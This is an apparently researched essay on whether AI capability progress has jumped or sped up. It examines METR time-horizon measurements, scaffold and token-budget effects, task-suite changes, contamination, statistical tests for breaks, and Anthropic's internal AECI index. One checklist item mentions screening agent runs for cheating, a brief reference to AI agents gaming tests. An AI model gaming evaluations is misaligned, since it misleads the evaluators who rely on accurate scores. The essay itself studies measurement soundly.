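Even changing the testing software can alter an apparent jump. METR ran five models on its original tasks in both its own software, Vivaria, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The table shows METR's horizons for three of the models, in minutes.

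| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The big step in Vivaria is a 2.4-fold gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, while in Inspect it is a 2.1-fold gain from o3 to Sonnet 4.5. Some of this difference is luck, because a model's results vary from run to run. METR compared scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. It concluded that these two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

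The way a scaffold manages context, the text a model can take into account at one time, could also create an apparent jump. In a long run, the scaffold has to select which earlier observations to keep, shorten or drop, and a model that loses track of what it has learned may have to start exploring again.

Suppose an older model scores 30% on a test in a standard scaffold. A new model scores 60% in the same scaffold, but 90% in one that uses its developer's own features for managing context. The 90% is useful to anyone who will use the model with those features. But someone who compared it with the older model's 30% would see the score triple instead of double, and would credit the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

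### Token budgets

To keep costs down, testers limit how many tokens an agent may use on each attempt. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, and higher settings use more tokens before the model acts. According to AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, raising the token limit rarely changed the results until recently, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors.

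In METR's scaffold comparison, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, and its success rate in Claude Code was still rising as it approached that limit. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary horizon barely changed.

Larger computing budgets appear to help newer models more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by researchers from AISI and the universities of Oxford and Harvard, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine, and drew on two of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. The study concluded that low-budget tests may miss progress in turning extra computation into better results. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with particularly notable gains in cybersecurity and software,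 and that newer models benefited disproportionately.

AISI also identified the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task. This minimum rose with the time the task takes a person, which suggests that long tasks need a minimum amount of computation however efficient the agent is. Each increase in the token budget can therefore let agents solve more long tasks. AISI had tested this only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and individual tasks varied a lot around the trend.

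A fixed budget can therefore hide progress and later make it look sudden. Suppose a task needs at least a million tokens for each hour it takes a human. With a budget of 8 million, no agent can complete a task longer than eight hours, so the horizons of successive models would bunch together near that limit. If the tester then raises the budget to 32 million, the budget allows tasks of up to 32 hours, and the next model's horizon might jump even if the model is no better than its predecessor. AISI says that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so budgets can affect apparent changes in the pace of progress as well as jumps in the horizon.

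*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends checking for budget effects by taking a model's finished runs and counting how many would still have succeeded under a lower limit. This avoids the random variation from running the model again, but it can't show what the model would have achieved with a higher limit. One model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its runs had a low limit from the start. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success generally rose with the budget, though by very different amounts for different models. On a defensive test, where agents investigate security incidents, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement.

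### Changes to the task suite

When METR replaced its original task suite (TH1) with TH1.1 in January 2026, the new tasks changed both the estimates for individual models and the apparent speed of progress.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
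| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the horizon grew about 4.6-fold per year on TH1 and 6.9-fold on TH1.1. The trend is steeper on TH1.1 because the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for newer models rose by between 7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 55% (GPT-5).

METR considers the change in trend a natural result of choosing the new tasks without a strict rule. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

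The 131-day doubling time falls within TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. The difference is therefore larger than the interval makes it seem.

Combining horizons from TH1 and TH1.1 can create an artificial jump between models. METR added Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to its chart on the same day in August 2025. Their TH1 horizons were 114 and 138 minutes, a ratio of 1.2. GPT-5's horizon on TH1.1 is 214 minutes, but METR did not re-estimate Opus 4.1 on that suite, so using the latest figure for each model gives a ratio of 1.9. The same problem could arise with the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. To tell whether a longer horizon reflects a better model or a different test, METR needs to run some older models on the new tasks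 too.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans seems to affect the estimated speed of progress less than the choice of tasks does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results to allow for this uncertainty, using code written almost entirely by AI. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis did not test whether harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would make the human times understate how hard those tasks are and could change the doubling time.

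### Targeted training and contamination

A model can also score higher on a test because its developer trained it on similar tasks. This targeted training can produce a real but narrow ability. It differs from contamination, in which the training data contain the test tasks or their solutions and the model may learn nothing that it can use elsewhere.

Shashwat Goel argued in a critique that developers could easily train for the 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite. The HCAST paper describes its tasks publicly, and those that take about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning problems. A developer could generate similar exercises or pay a data company to write them.

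Such training could have raised the measured horizon considerably. As calculated earlier, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points in the average score, or about ten more tasks solved in a suite of 170. If training turned ten of those 14 tasks from certain failures into certain successes, the horizon would roughly double. The effect would be smaller if many of the ten came from large families, because METR gives such tasks less weight.

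Goel was concerned that METR measures the skills developers are already working on, such as cybersecurity and machine learning, which makes its results a poor guide to other work. If a developer suddenly put more effort into these skills, the horizon could jump without a similar gain elsewhere. Goel did not accuse developers of training to look good on METR's chart. These skills are commercially useful, so developers have good reason to work on them anyway.

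Some readers replied that the exponential trend does not depend on these few tasks, because it covers six years and also appears in other datasets. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at different horizons. This defends the long-run trend well but any single jump less well, since a few tasks can greatly affect the difference between one model's horizon and the next. The argument about one-to-four-hour tasks also can't explain much of the progress in 2026, because a model that had practised only on tasks of that length would still fail most eight-hour tasks and so could not reach a horizon of 12 hours.

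METR keeps some tasks private, and when it tests open models on them it uses only providers that store no data. Comparing a model's gains on public and private tasks can therefore help show whether it trained on the public tasks or similar ones. Opus 4.6's horizon was much shorter on the private tasks alone, as one would expect if it had. But the private tasks could be harder, and estimates this close to the suite's ceiling are sensitive to any change in the tasks. Stronger evidence of such training would be a new model that far outperformed its predecessor on public tasks but not on private tasks of similar length and kind.

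Keeping tasks private helps less against targeted training, because a model can practise on similar problems without seeing the private ones. To guard against targeted training, a tester needs a suite with different kinds of tasks. Another suite of automatically scored programming problems might show the same jump for the same reason.

### A checklist for claimed jumps

Identical conditions make a comparison fair, but they can also hide a real gain, for example if the new model can make use of a larger budget and the old one can't. A tester should therefore compare the models under identical conditions first and then give each the set-up that suits it best. A claim that a new model has jumped ahead of an older one is more credible if it passes these checks:

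- Both models attempted the same version of the same tasks, and the gain remains when the tester leaves out the public ones.
- Both models worked in the same scaffold, with the same prompts and the same way of managing context.
- Both had the same token budget and comparable reasoning effort, and the tester has checked how a larger budget changes the gap.
- The same monitor and reviewers screened both sets of runs for cheating, and the gain appears under METR's standard rule as well as when the tester discards the cheating runs.
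- A second suite, written by other people and containing different kinds of tasks, also shows an unusually large gain for the same model.

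## Testing the frontier trend for jumps and changes of speed

A gain can pass all of these checks and still be no larger than the trend predicts. To call it a jump, a researcher has to estimate the new model's expected position on the trend and how far models usually fall from the trend. The table lists most of the models that have held the record on METR's chart since 2023.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
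|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
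| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 394 minutes | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not given |

The o1 figure comes from Lee, and the Astra figure comes from press reports on the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. The figures for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predate METR's March 2026 correction, so they may be up to 20% too high. The table omits a few record-holders, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which came out between GPT-4o and o1.

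### A regression with two extra terms

To test for a break, a researcher can fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and allow it to shift and to bend at a chosen date:

log₂ h = a + b · t + c · J + d · J · (t − t₀)

Here h is a model's horizon, t is its release date in years, and t₀ is the date of the suspected break. J is 0 for models released before t₀ and 1 for the rest. The speed before the break is b, in doublings per year, c is the size of the jump at the break, in doublings, and d is the change in speed after the break, in doublings per year.

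In the invented histories, the horizon at first doubled every six months, so b is 2. For the threefold jump in level, c is 1.58 and d is 0, and for the change of speed, c is 0 and d is 2. With real data, the researcher estimates all four constants together and checks whether c and d are large compared with their standard errors, which measure how much the estimates would vary by chance.

A single model after the break isn't enough to estimate both c and d, because a jump and a faster trend could each account for its position. With two models, the new line passes exactly through both, however wrong their estimated horizons are. A change of speed also takes time to become visible. If the doubling time fell from 131 days to 89, the horizon six months later would be only 1.6 times as long as on the old trend.

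### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 was a jump

Opus 4.6 is a good test case because its estimate caused so much alarm. Anthropic released it 182 days after OpenAI released GPT-5. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated for models since 2023, it should double 1.39 times in that period, rising from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 561. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, or 720 minutes, which is 0.36 doublings above the prediction, or about seven weeks of progress. The interval around METR's estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours and spans 3.7 doublings, about ten times the excess.

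If METR's correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the excess would grow to 0.68 doublings. The choice of trend matters even more:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon of Opus 4.6 | METR's estimate compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 6.8 hours | 0.82 doublings above |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 9.3 hours | 0.36 doublings above |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 14.7 hours | 0.29 doublings below |

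A prediction based on one model is also affected by any error in that model's horizon, which a regression avoids by using several models. The straight line that best fits the six models in the table from o1 to GPT-5.2 has a doubling time of 115 days. It gives a horizon of 562 minutes at Opus 4.6's release date, almost exactly the same as the single-model prediction. The estimated jump, c, is therefore again 0.36 doublings, with a standard error of 0.32. Its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 1.2 doublings, which includes both no jump and a jump of more than a factor of two.

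With so few models, the jump would need to be at least 0.9 doublings, or about 1.8-fold, to be statistically significant. Lowering the time horizons of GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 20% raises c to 0.76 doublings, which is still too small to be significant.

The six models lie much closer to the line than their intervals would suggest. They are typically a quarter of a doubling away from it, while GPT-5's interval spans two doublings. The main reason is that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together, though a model near the suite's ceiling shifts less closely with the others. The standard error of 0.32 is therefore probably too small for Opus 4.6.

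When a series includes only record-setting models, the newest record is more likely to be too high than too low. If several companies release models of similar ability, the one whose time horizon METR happens to overestimate is the most likely to set the record. This bias grows with the number of models close enough in ability to set it.

### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

The test above used Opus 4.6's release as the break date because the model's high estimate had drawn attention to it. Choosing a date this way makes a false alarm more likely. If growth is steady and a researcher fixes the date in advance, they will find a break one time in 20 with a test at the usual 5% level. A researcher who tries ten dates and reports the most striking one would find a break 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The tests share most of their data, which lowers the figure, but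 it stays well above 5%. Choosing between task suites, starting years and success rates after seeing the results raises it again.

One remedy is to include the search in the test. The researcher simulates many histories with steady growth and realistic scatter, finds the best break in each, and counts how often it is at least as strong as the one in the real data. The real break is good evidence of a change only if the simulations rarely produce one as strong.

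Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes every additional number that a formula has to estimate. For a regression it is

BIC = n · ln(S / n) + k · ln n

where n is the number of models, S is the sum of their squared distances from the line and k is the number of fitted constants. Lower is better. For the seven models from o1 to Opus 4.6, adding a jump at Opus 4.6 improves the first term by 1.9 and worsens the second by 1.9, so the result is a tie. If the break date counts as another fitted number, because the researcher picked it from the data, the line without a jump comes out ahead by about 2. Seven models are few for BIC, which statisticians derived for large samples, so this is only a rough guide.

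Cross-validation instead tests how well a curve predicts results that were not used to fit it. For a trend over time, the researcher fits the curve to the early models, predicts the later ones, adds the next model to the data and repeats. A curve with an unnecessary break will match the old data closely but tend to predict badly. But no curve fitted to data from before a jump can predict the jump, so cross-validation becomes useful for finding the best description once some models have appeared after it.

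### What a falling doubling time can mean

METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth looks faster when the series starts later. If growth had been steady, the starting year should have made little difference. With a later start, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval excludes the 196 days estimated for models since 2019.

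Many readers took this as a change of speed. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* put the new doubling time at about 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by roughly ten each year, compared with 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months.

But a single jump in the level of the horizon would produce the same pattern. Suppose the horizon always doubles every 180 days, apart from one threefold jump. The average doubling time would be 129 days over a two-year period that includes the jump, and 159 days over a six-year one. The shorter the period around the jump, the faster growth appears, even though the speed before and after is the same. In METR's data, the horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4o to 40 minutes with o1, which is three doublings in under seven months. Any trend that starts in early 2024 includes this rise, which helps explain why METR's shortest doubling time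 is for that period.

A forecast made before the results came in is a cleaner test than a doubling time calculated afterwards. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments that much larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring very fast progress in 2025. He had thought such progress could mean an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the suite METR then used. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster without any very large jumps.

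Evidence from 2026 also fits a trend that sped up and then kept about the same speed. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) recalculated the trend in October 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost identical to METR's January estimate of 131 days. A large further acceleration during 2026 should have shortened the doubling time. This is weak evidence, though, because METR's March correction had lowered recent horizons and the suite could no longer measure the best models well.

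### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most careful test so far is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It compared eight curves on four measures of capability: METR's 50% horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

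The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to at least the first four or five AI models, predicted the later ones, then added another model and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their prediction errors over the following six months. It then removed single data points or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking changed.

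Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In terms of the regression above, c and d were both positive, which means there was both a jump in level and a change of speed.

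Separating models by type rather than by date avoids having to search for the best break date. It doesn't remove hindsight entirely, because the researchers already knew that scores had climbed after o1. They also point out that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and models spent more computation on each answer. The comparison can date the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but it can't show which of these changes caused it.

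Epoch also checked whether the apparent speed came from how it selected models. Companies now release models more often, and a series with more frequent records can look faster for that reason alone. The main conclusions held when Epoch repeated the analysis with only the main numbered releases from three companies, and with daily values interpolated between records.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than that for a sudden break. On each individual measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Over two years, a smooth acceleration may look much like a jump followed by a faster straight line, particularly when only a few models set records in the months around the supposed jump.

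The rise in time horizon from GPT-4o to o1 lies mostly in the range where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. This flat range is unlikely to have created the jump in METR's series, because Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability rose in step with METR's horizons. Epoch also found the same pattern in the ECI and the mathematics index, neither of which uses data on how long tasks take people.

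Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this set-up. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have deliberately tried to improve performance. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

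### The sigmoid hypothesis

Some researchers read the same data as a sign that growth was slowing. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-holding models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that the steepest growth was already over when the paper was published in February 2026.

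The sigmoid had a much lower average squared error than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), but Ge and colleagues say the two fits aren't directly comparable. They measured errors in minutes rather than doublings, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the original suite, and missing it by 10% adds ten times as much squared error as predicting twice the correct horizon for GPT-4. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally.

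A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. The leading models around June 2025 were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite, and Grok 4, with 109. If those values were about half the maximum, the horizon would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

Later models soon passed that level. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. The evidence is much stronger for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose intervals start at 5 hours and 8.5 hours, well above 200 minutes. The move to the TH1.1 task suite between these measurements could not plausibly explain the difference, since it raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%.

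METR had warned that fitting a sigmoid while growth is still exponential gives very different ceilings for small differences in the data. Results from the next five months ruled out the ceiling fitted here.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two sigmoids. One represents the capability of the base language model, and the other represents how much reasoning multiplies it. They estimated that the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Under this model, growth could look exponential for years because a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. They proved that a product of such curves grows exponentially at first, slows as one component after another levels off, and flattens once the last has leveled off.

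This can make progress look steady or make it change speed. Suppose, for example, that each new technique multiplies the horizon by eight over 18 months and then stops helping. If a new technique arrives every 18 months, the horizon doubles every six months without interruption. If two techniques overlap, it doubles every three months until the older one stops helping. If the next one arrives late, growth pauses. Past growth would do nothing to sustain future growth, so forecasters could learn little from a long straight line on METR's chart about when the next pause might come.

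The later data are less decisive against this version. After its inflection point, reasoning's contribution could at most double, and the base component would have little growth left, so the horizon should only about double after June 2026. Press accounts of METR's November update report no slowdown, but five months at the recent pace is only one and a half doublings, which is hardly enough to contradict the model. Refitting the model with a later inflection point would also be easy. Ge and colleagues presented it as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a forecast, and the failure of the single sigmoid does not refute the general idea that exponential growth needs a continuing supply of breakthroughs.

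### Claude Mythos Preview

Many people saw Mythos Preview as the next large jump. The line through the seven models since o1, including Opus 4.6, doubles every 110 days and reaches 15 hours in early April 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is almost on the line, although the suite's ceiling could hide a much larger gain.

The 80% horizon is more informative here because it still lies within the range the suite covers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. The figure for Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour. At a doubling time of 110 days, the two months between the models should have multiplied the horizon by 1.5, but it more than tripled. That would put Mythos Preview more than one doubling above the trend.

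Much of this gap may come from Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks. Without them, its 80% horizon would be more than two hours, and the excess for Mythos Preview would shrink to less than half a doubling. A fair comparison would also exclude Mythos Preview's failures on very short tasks, which might restore part of the difference. A jump in reliability at Mythos Preview is therefore possible, but its size depends on a few easy tasks.

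On the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, the per-step error rate calculated earlier fell more slowly than a halving every 110 days from Opus 4.6 to the April version of Mythos Preview, and much faster than that from the April version to the May version. With ten attempts per version of Mythos Preview, chance could explain either departure from that rate.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of work than METR's suite. He also thought much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs rather than from larger models. If he is right about the ECI, any jump was mostly confined to software. Anthropic's own index, in which thezvi sees a lasting change of speed, allows for a broader change.

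### METR's update of November 2026

The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 allow a better test of whether growth continued. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the length of task frontier models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. That is 110 days, the same doubling time as for the seven models from o1 to Opus 4.6. That trend reaches 39 hours when extended to Astra's release in early September, close to the reported working week.

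The agreement is partly luck. The seven models scatter so widely around the line that any horizon from 20 to 76 hours would have been compatible with it. The press reports also give only a round figure, and the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If experts overestimated those times by a factor of two, Astra's true horizon would be closer to 20 hours, near the lower end of that range. Even so, a line fitted to data ending in February predicted the best system of September reasonably well, as one would expect if the trend sped up around the time of the first reasoning models and has had no large break since.

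The older, slower trend was less accurate. Growth from GPT-5's horizon with a doubling time of 196 days would have reached only 14 hours by September. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case the recent doubling time was shorter. She gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Astra seems to have reached roughly 40 hours almost four months before the end of the year.

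METR's headline doubling time in 2025 was seven months, which amounts to roughly a threefold increase over a year, compared with roughly tenfold for a doubling time of 3.6 months. Some news coverage makes this change of speed easy to miss. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which would make 3.6 months almost no change.

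### Tasks that need judgement

Progress is harder to place on a trend for the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, so a model can evidently be borderline above the bar without producing something they would use.

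This is progress, but it can't be converted into a doubling time. The grades are a few ordered categories, and nobody knows whether they are evenly spaced. Steadily improving models could stay "clearly below the bar" for several releases and then move up two grades in a few months. A single comparison across a year can't distinguish a steady climb from a jump between two particular models.

Grading every release in between would help, especially if the graders did not know which model had produced each evaluation. They could also compare evaluations in pairs and record the better one, which would give a finer scale than a pass mark. Both methods take much more of researchers' time than running an automatic scorer, and experts may disagree about what makes an evaluation good. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

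## What measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI show since late 2025

AI companies have test scores for unreleased models and records of how often agents succeed at the companies' own research. These data could show a change in the speed of AI progress before any public chart does. Some of both became public in November 2026, when METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents.

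### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 key employees and examined scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, internal surveys, spending on agents and the amount of code employees had written. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

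The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Straight-line progress on such an index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured.

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and internal records, METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the team did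 not fully agree on this.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the AECI graph, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about the causes.

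### A jump at Mythos or a change of speed

A single jump during the year could also have made the slope steeper, just as one can shorten METR's doubling times. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of Anthropic models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that it was about five times larger than earlier models, because it cost about five times as much to use.

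In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a trend line through its best models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter. So the new series of larger models started at a higher level, while the existing series continued to improve at its old pace.

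A larger model can produce such a jump without any change in the pace of research. Todd noted that an unusually big increase in training compute makes abilities arrive earlier, but that a company can't keep increasing compute at that rate. He also considered that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, or that AI might be starting to speed up its own development. He suggested checking whether Mythos Preview reached an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would be six months of progress in two. It reached about four hours on METR's chart.

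The table shows how much a jump could explain, using Anthropic's old slope of 13.6 points a year and its estimate of 5.8 points for the jump.

| History after October 2025 | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Old speed, no jump | 13.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Jump at Mythos, then the old speed | 19.4 points | 13.6 points |
| Jump at Mythos and 1.5 times the old speed | 26.2 points | 20.4 points |
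| 1.9 times the old speed, no jump | 25.8 points | 25.8 points |

A jump alone would make progress in the first year look 1.4 times as fast as usual, well short of 1.9. But a jump combined with a moderate speedup would produce almost the same first-year gain as a near-doubling of speed. These two possibilities can be clearly told apart only in the second year, which has barely begun.

### What the unreleased models add

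METR's graph includes three models that Anthropic had not released when METR assessed them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. After a jump in April, growth at the old speed and growth at 1.9 times that speed would diverge by about one AECI point a month, reaching about six points by October, as large as the jump itself. Because the models were trained late enough for this difference to show, thezvi thinks they rule out a jump without faster growth afterwards.

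dprkay's reanalysis draws on both explanations, combining a jump with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the faster slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview existed, it is 1.69 times as steep. A delay makes sense because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train the next one with its help. Both values lie inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different lines and did not formally test which fit best, so the exercise shows only that a jump remains compatible with the data.

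The new points are also less independent than they look. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the graph as public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one underlying model. The internal version in each pair scores 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic later released a variant of Model 3 as Claude Mythos 5.2, and that the early version METR received was better at AI research than the released one.

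Comparing this year's internal versions with earlier years' public versions therefore exaggerates the speed-up, but only slightly. A difference of 1.65 points is about six weeks of progress at the old rate, and over one year it would raise the ratio by about 0.12. The larger problem is that Model 4 is then the only one of the three without a public counterpart, so much of the case against a simple jump depends on a single recent model.

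Model 2 shows no second jump. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but said the gain was much smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects this score understates Model 2, which improved much more on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A general index may not show a jump in one kind of work if scores on the other benchmarks barely change.

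Anthropic's Opus models stayed on the old trend in the spring but have since improved quickly. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the trend for the remaining models rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training Opus on the outputs of Mythos, a method called distillation, which would let Opus catch up for a while. If that is the main cause, Opus's growth should slow once it has caught up. dprkay guesses that Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, but that for much of 2026 it progressed closer to 1.5 times as fast.

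### Possible errors in the index

One weakness of AECI could make the acceleration look larger than it was. Like METR's suite, the index relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so a doubling of speed on the index may correspond to a smaller gain on loosely defined work.

The other is the baseline. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would inflate every later ratio. If the company's normal speed was a quarter higher, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. Any catching up with competitors after October 2025 would also inflate the ratio, because it would add gains that can't continue once Anthropic has drawn level.

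The index could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and an average over a whole year would understate that rise. METR also saw evidence that AECI sometimes grew more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates rose through 2026. The Opus 4.7 card had placed that model on the old trend. The card for Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure, 1.9, is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer unreleased models. With so few models after the supposed break, each new one can move the fitted slope considerably, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks does not mean that research sped up by a quarter in that time.

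In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, the company said the speed-up was significant but had not reached a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

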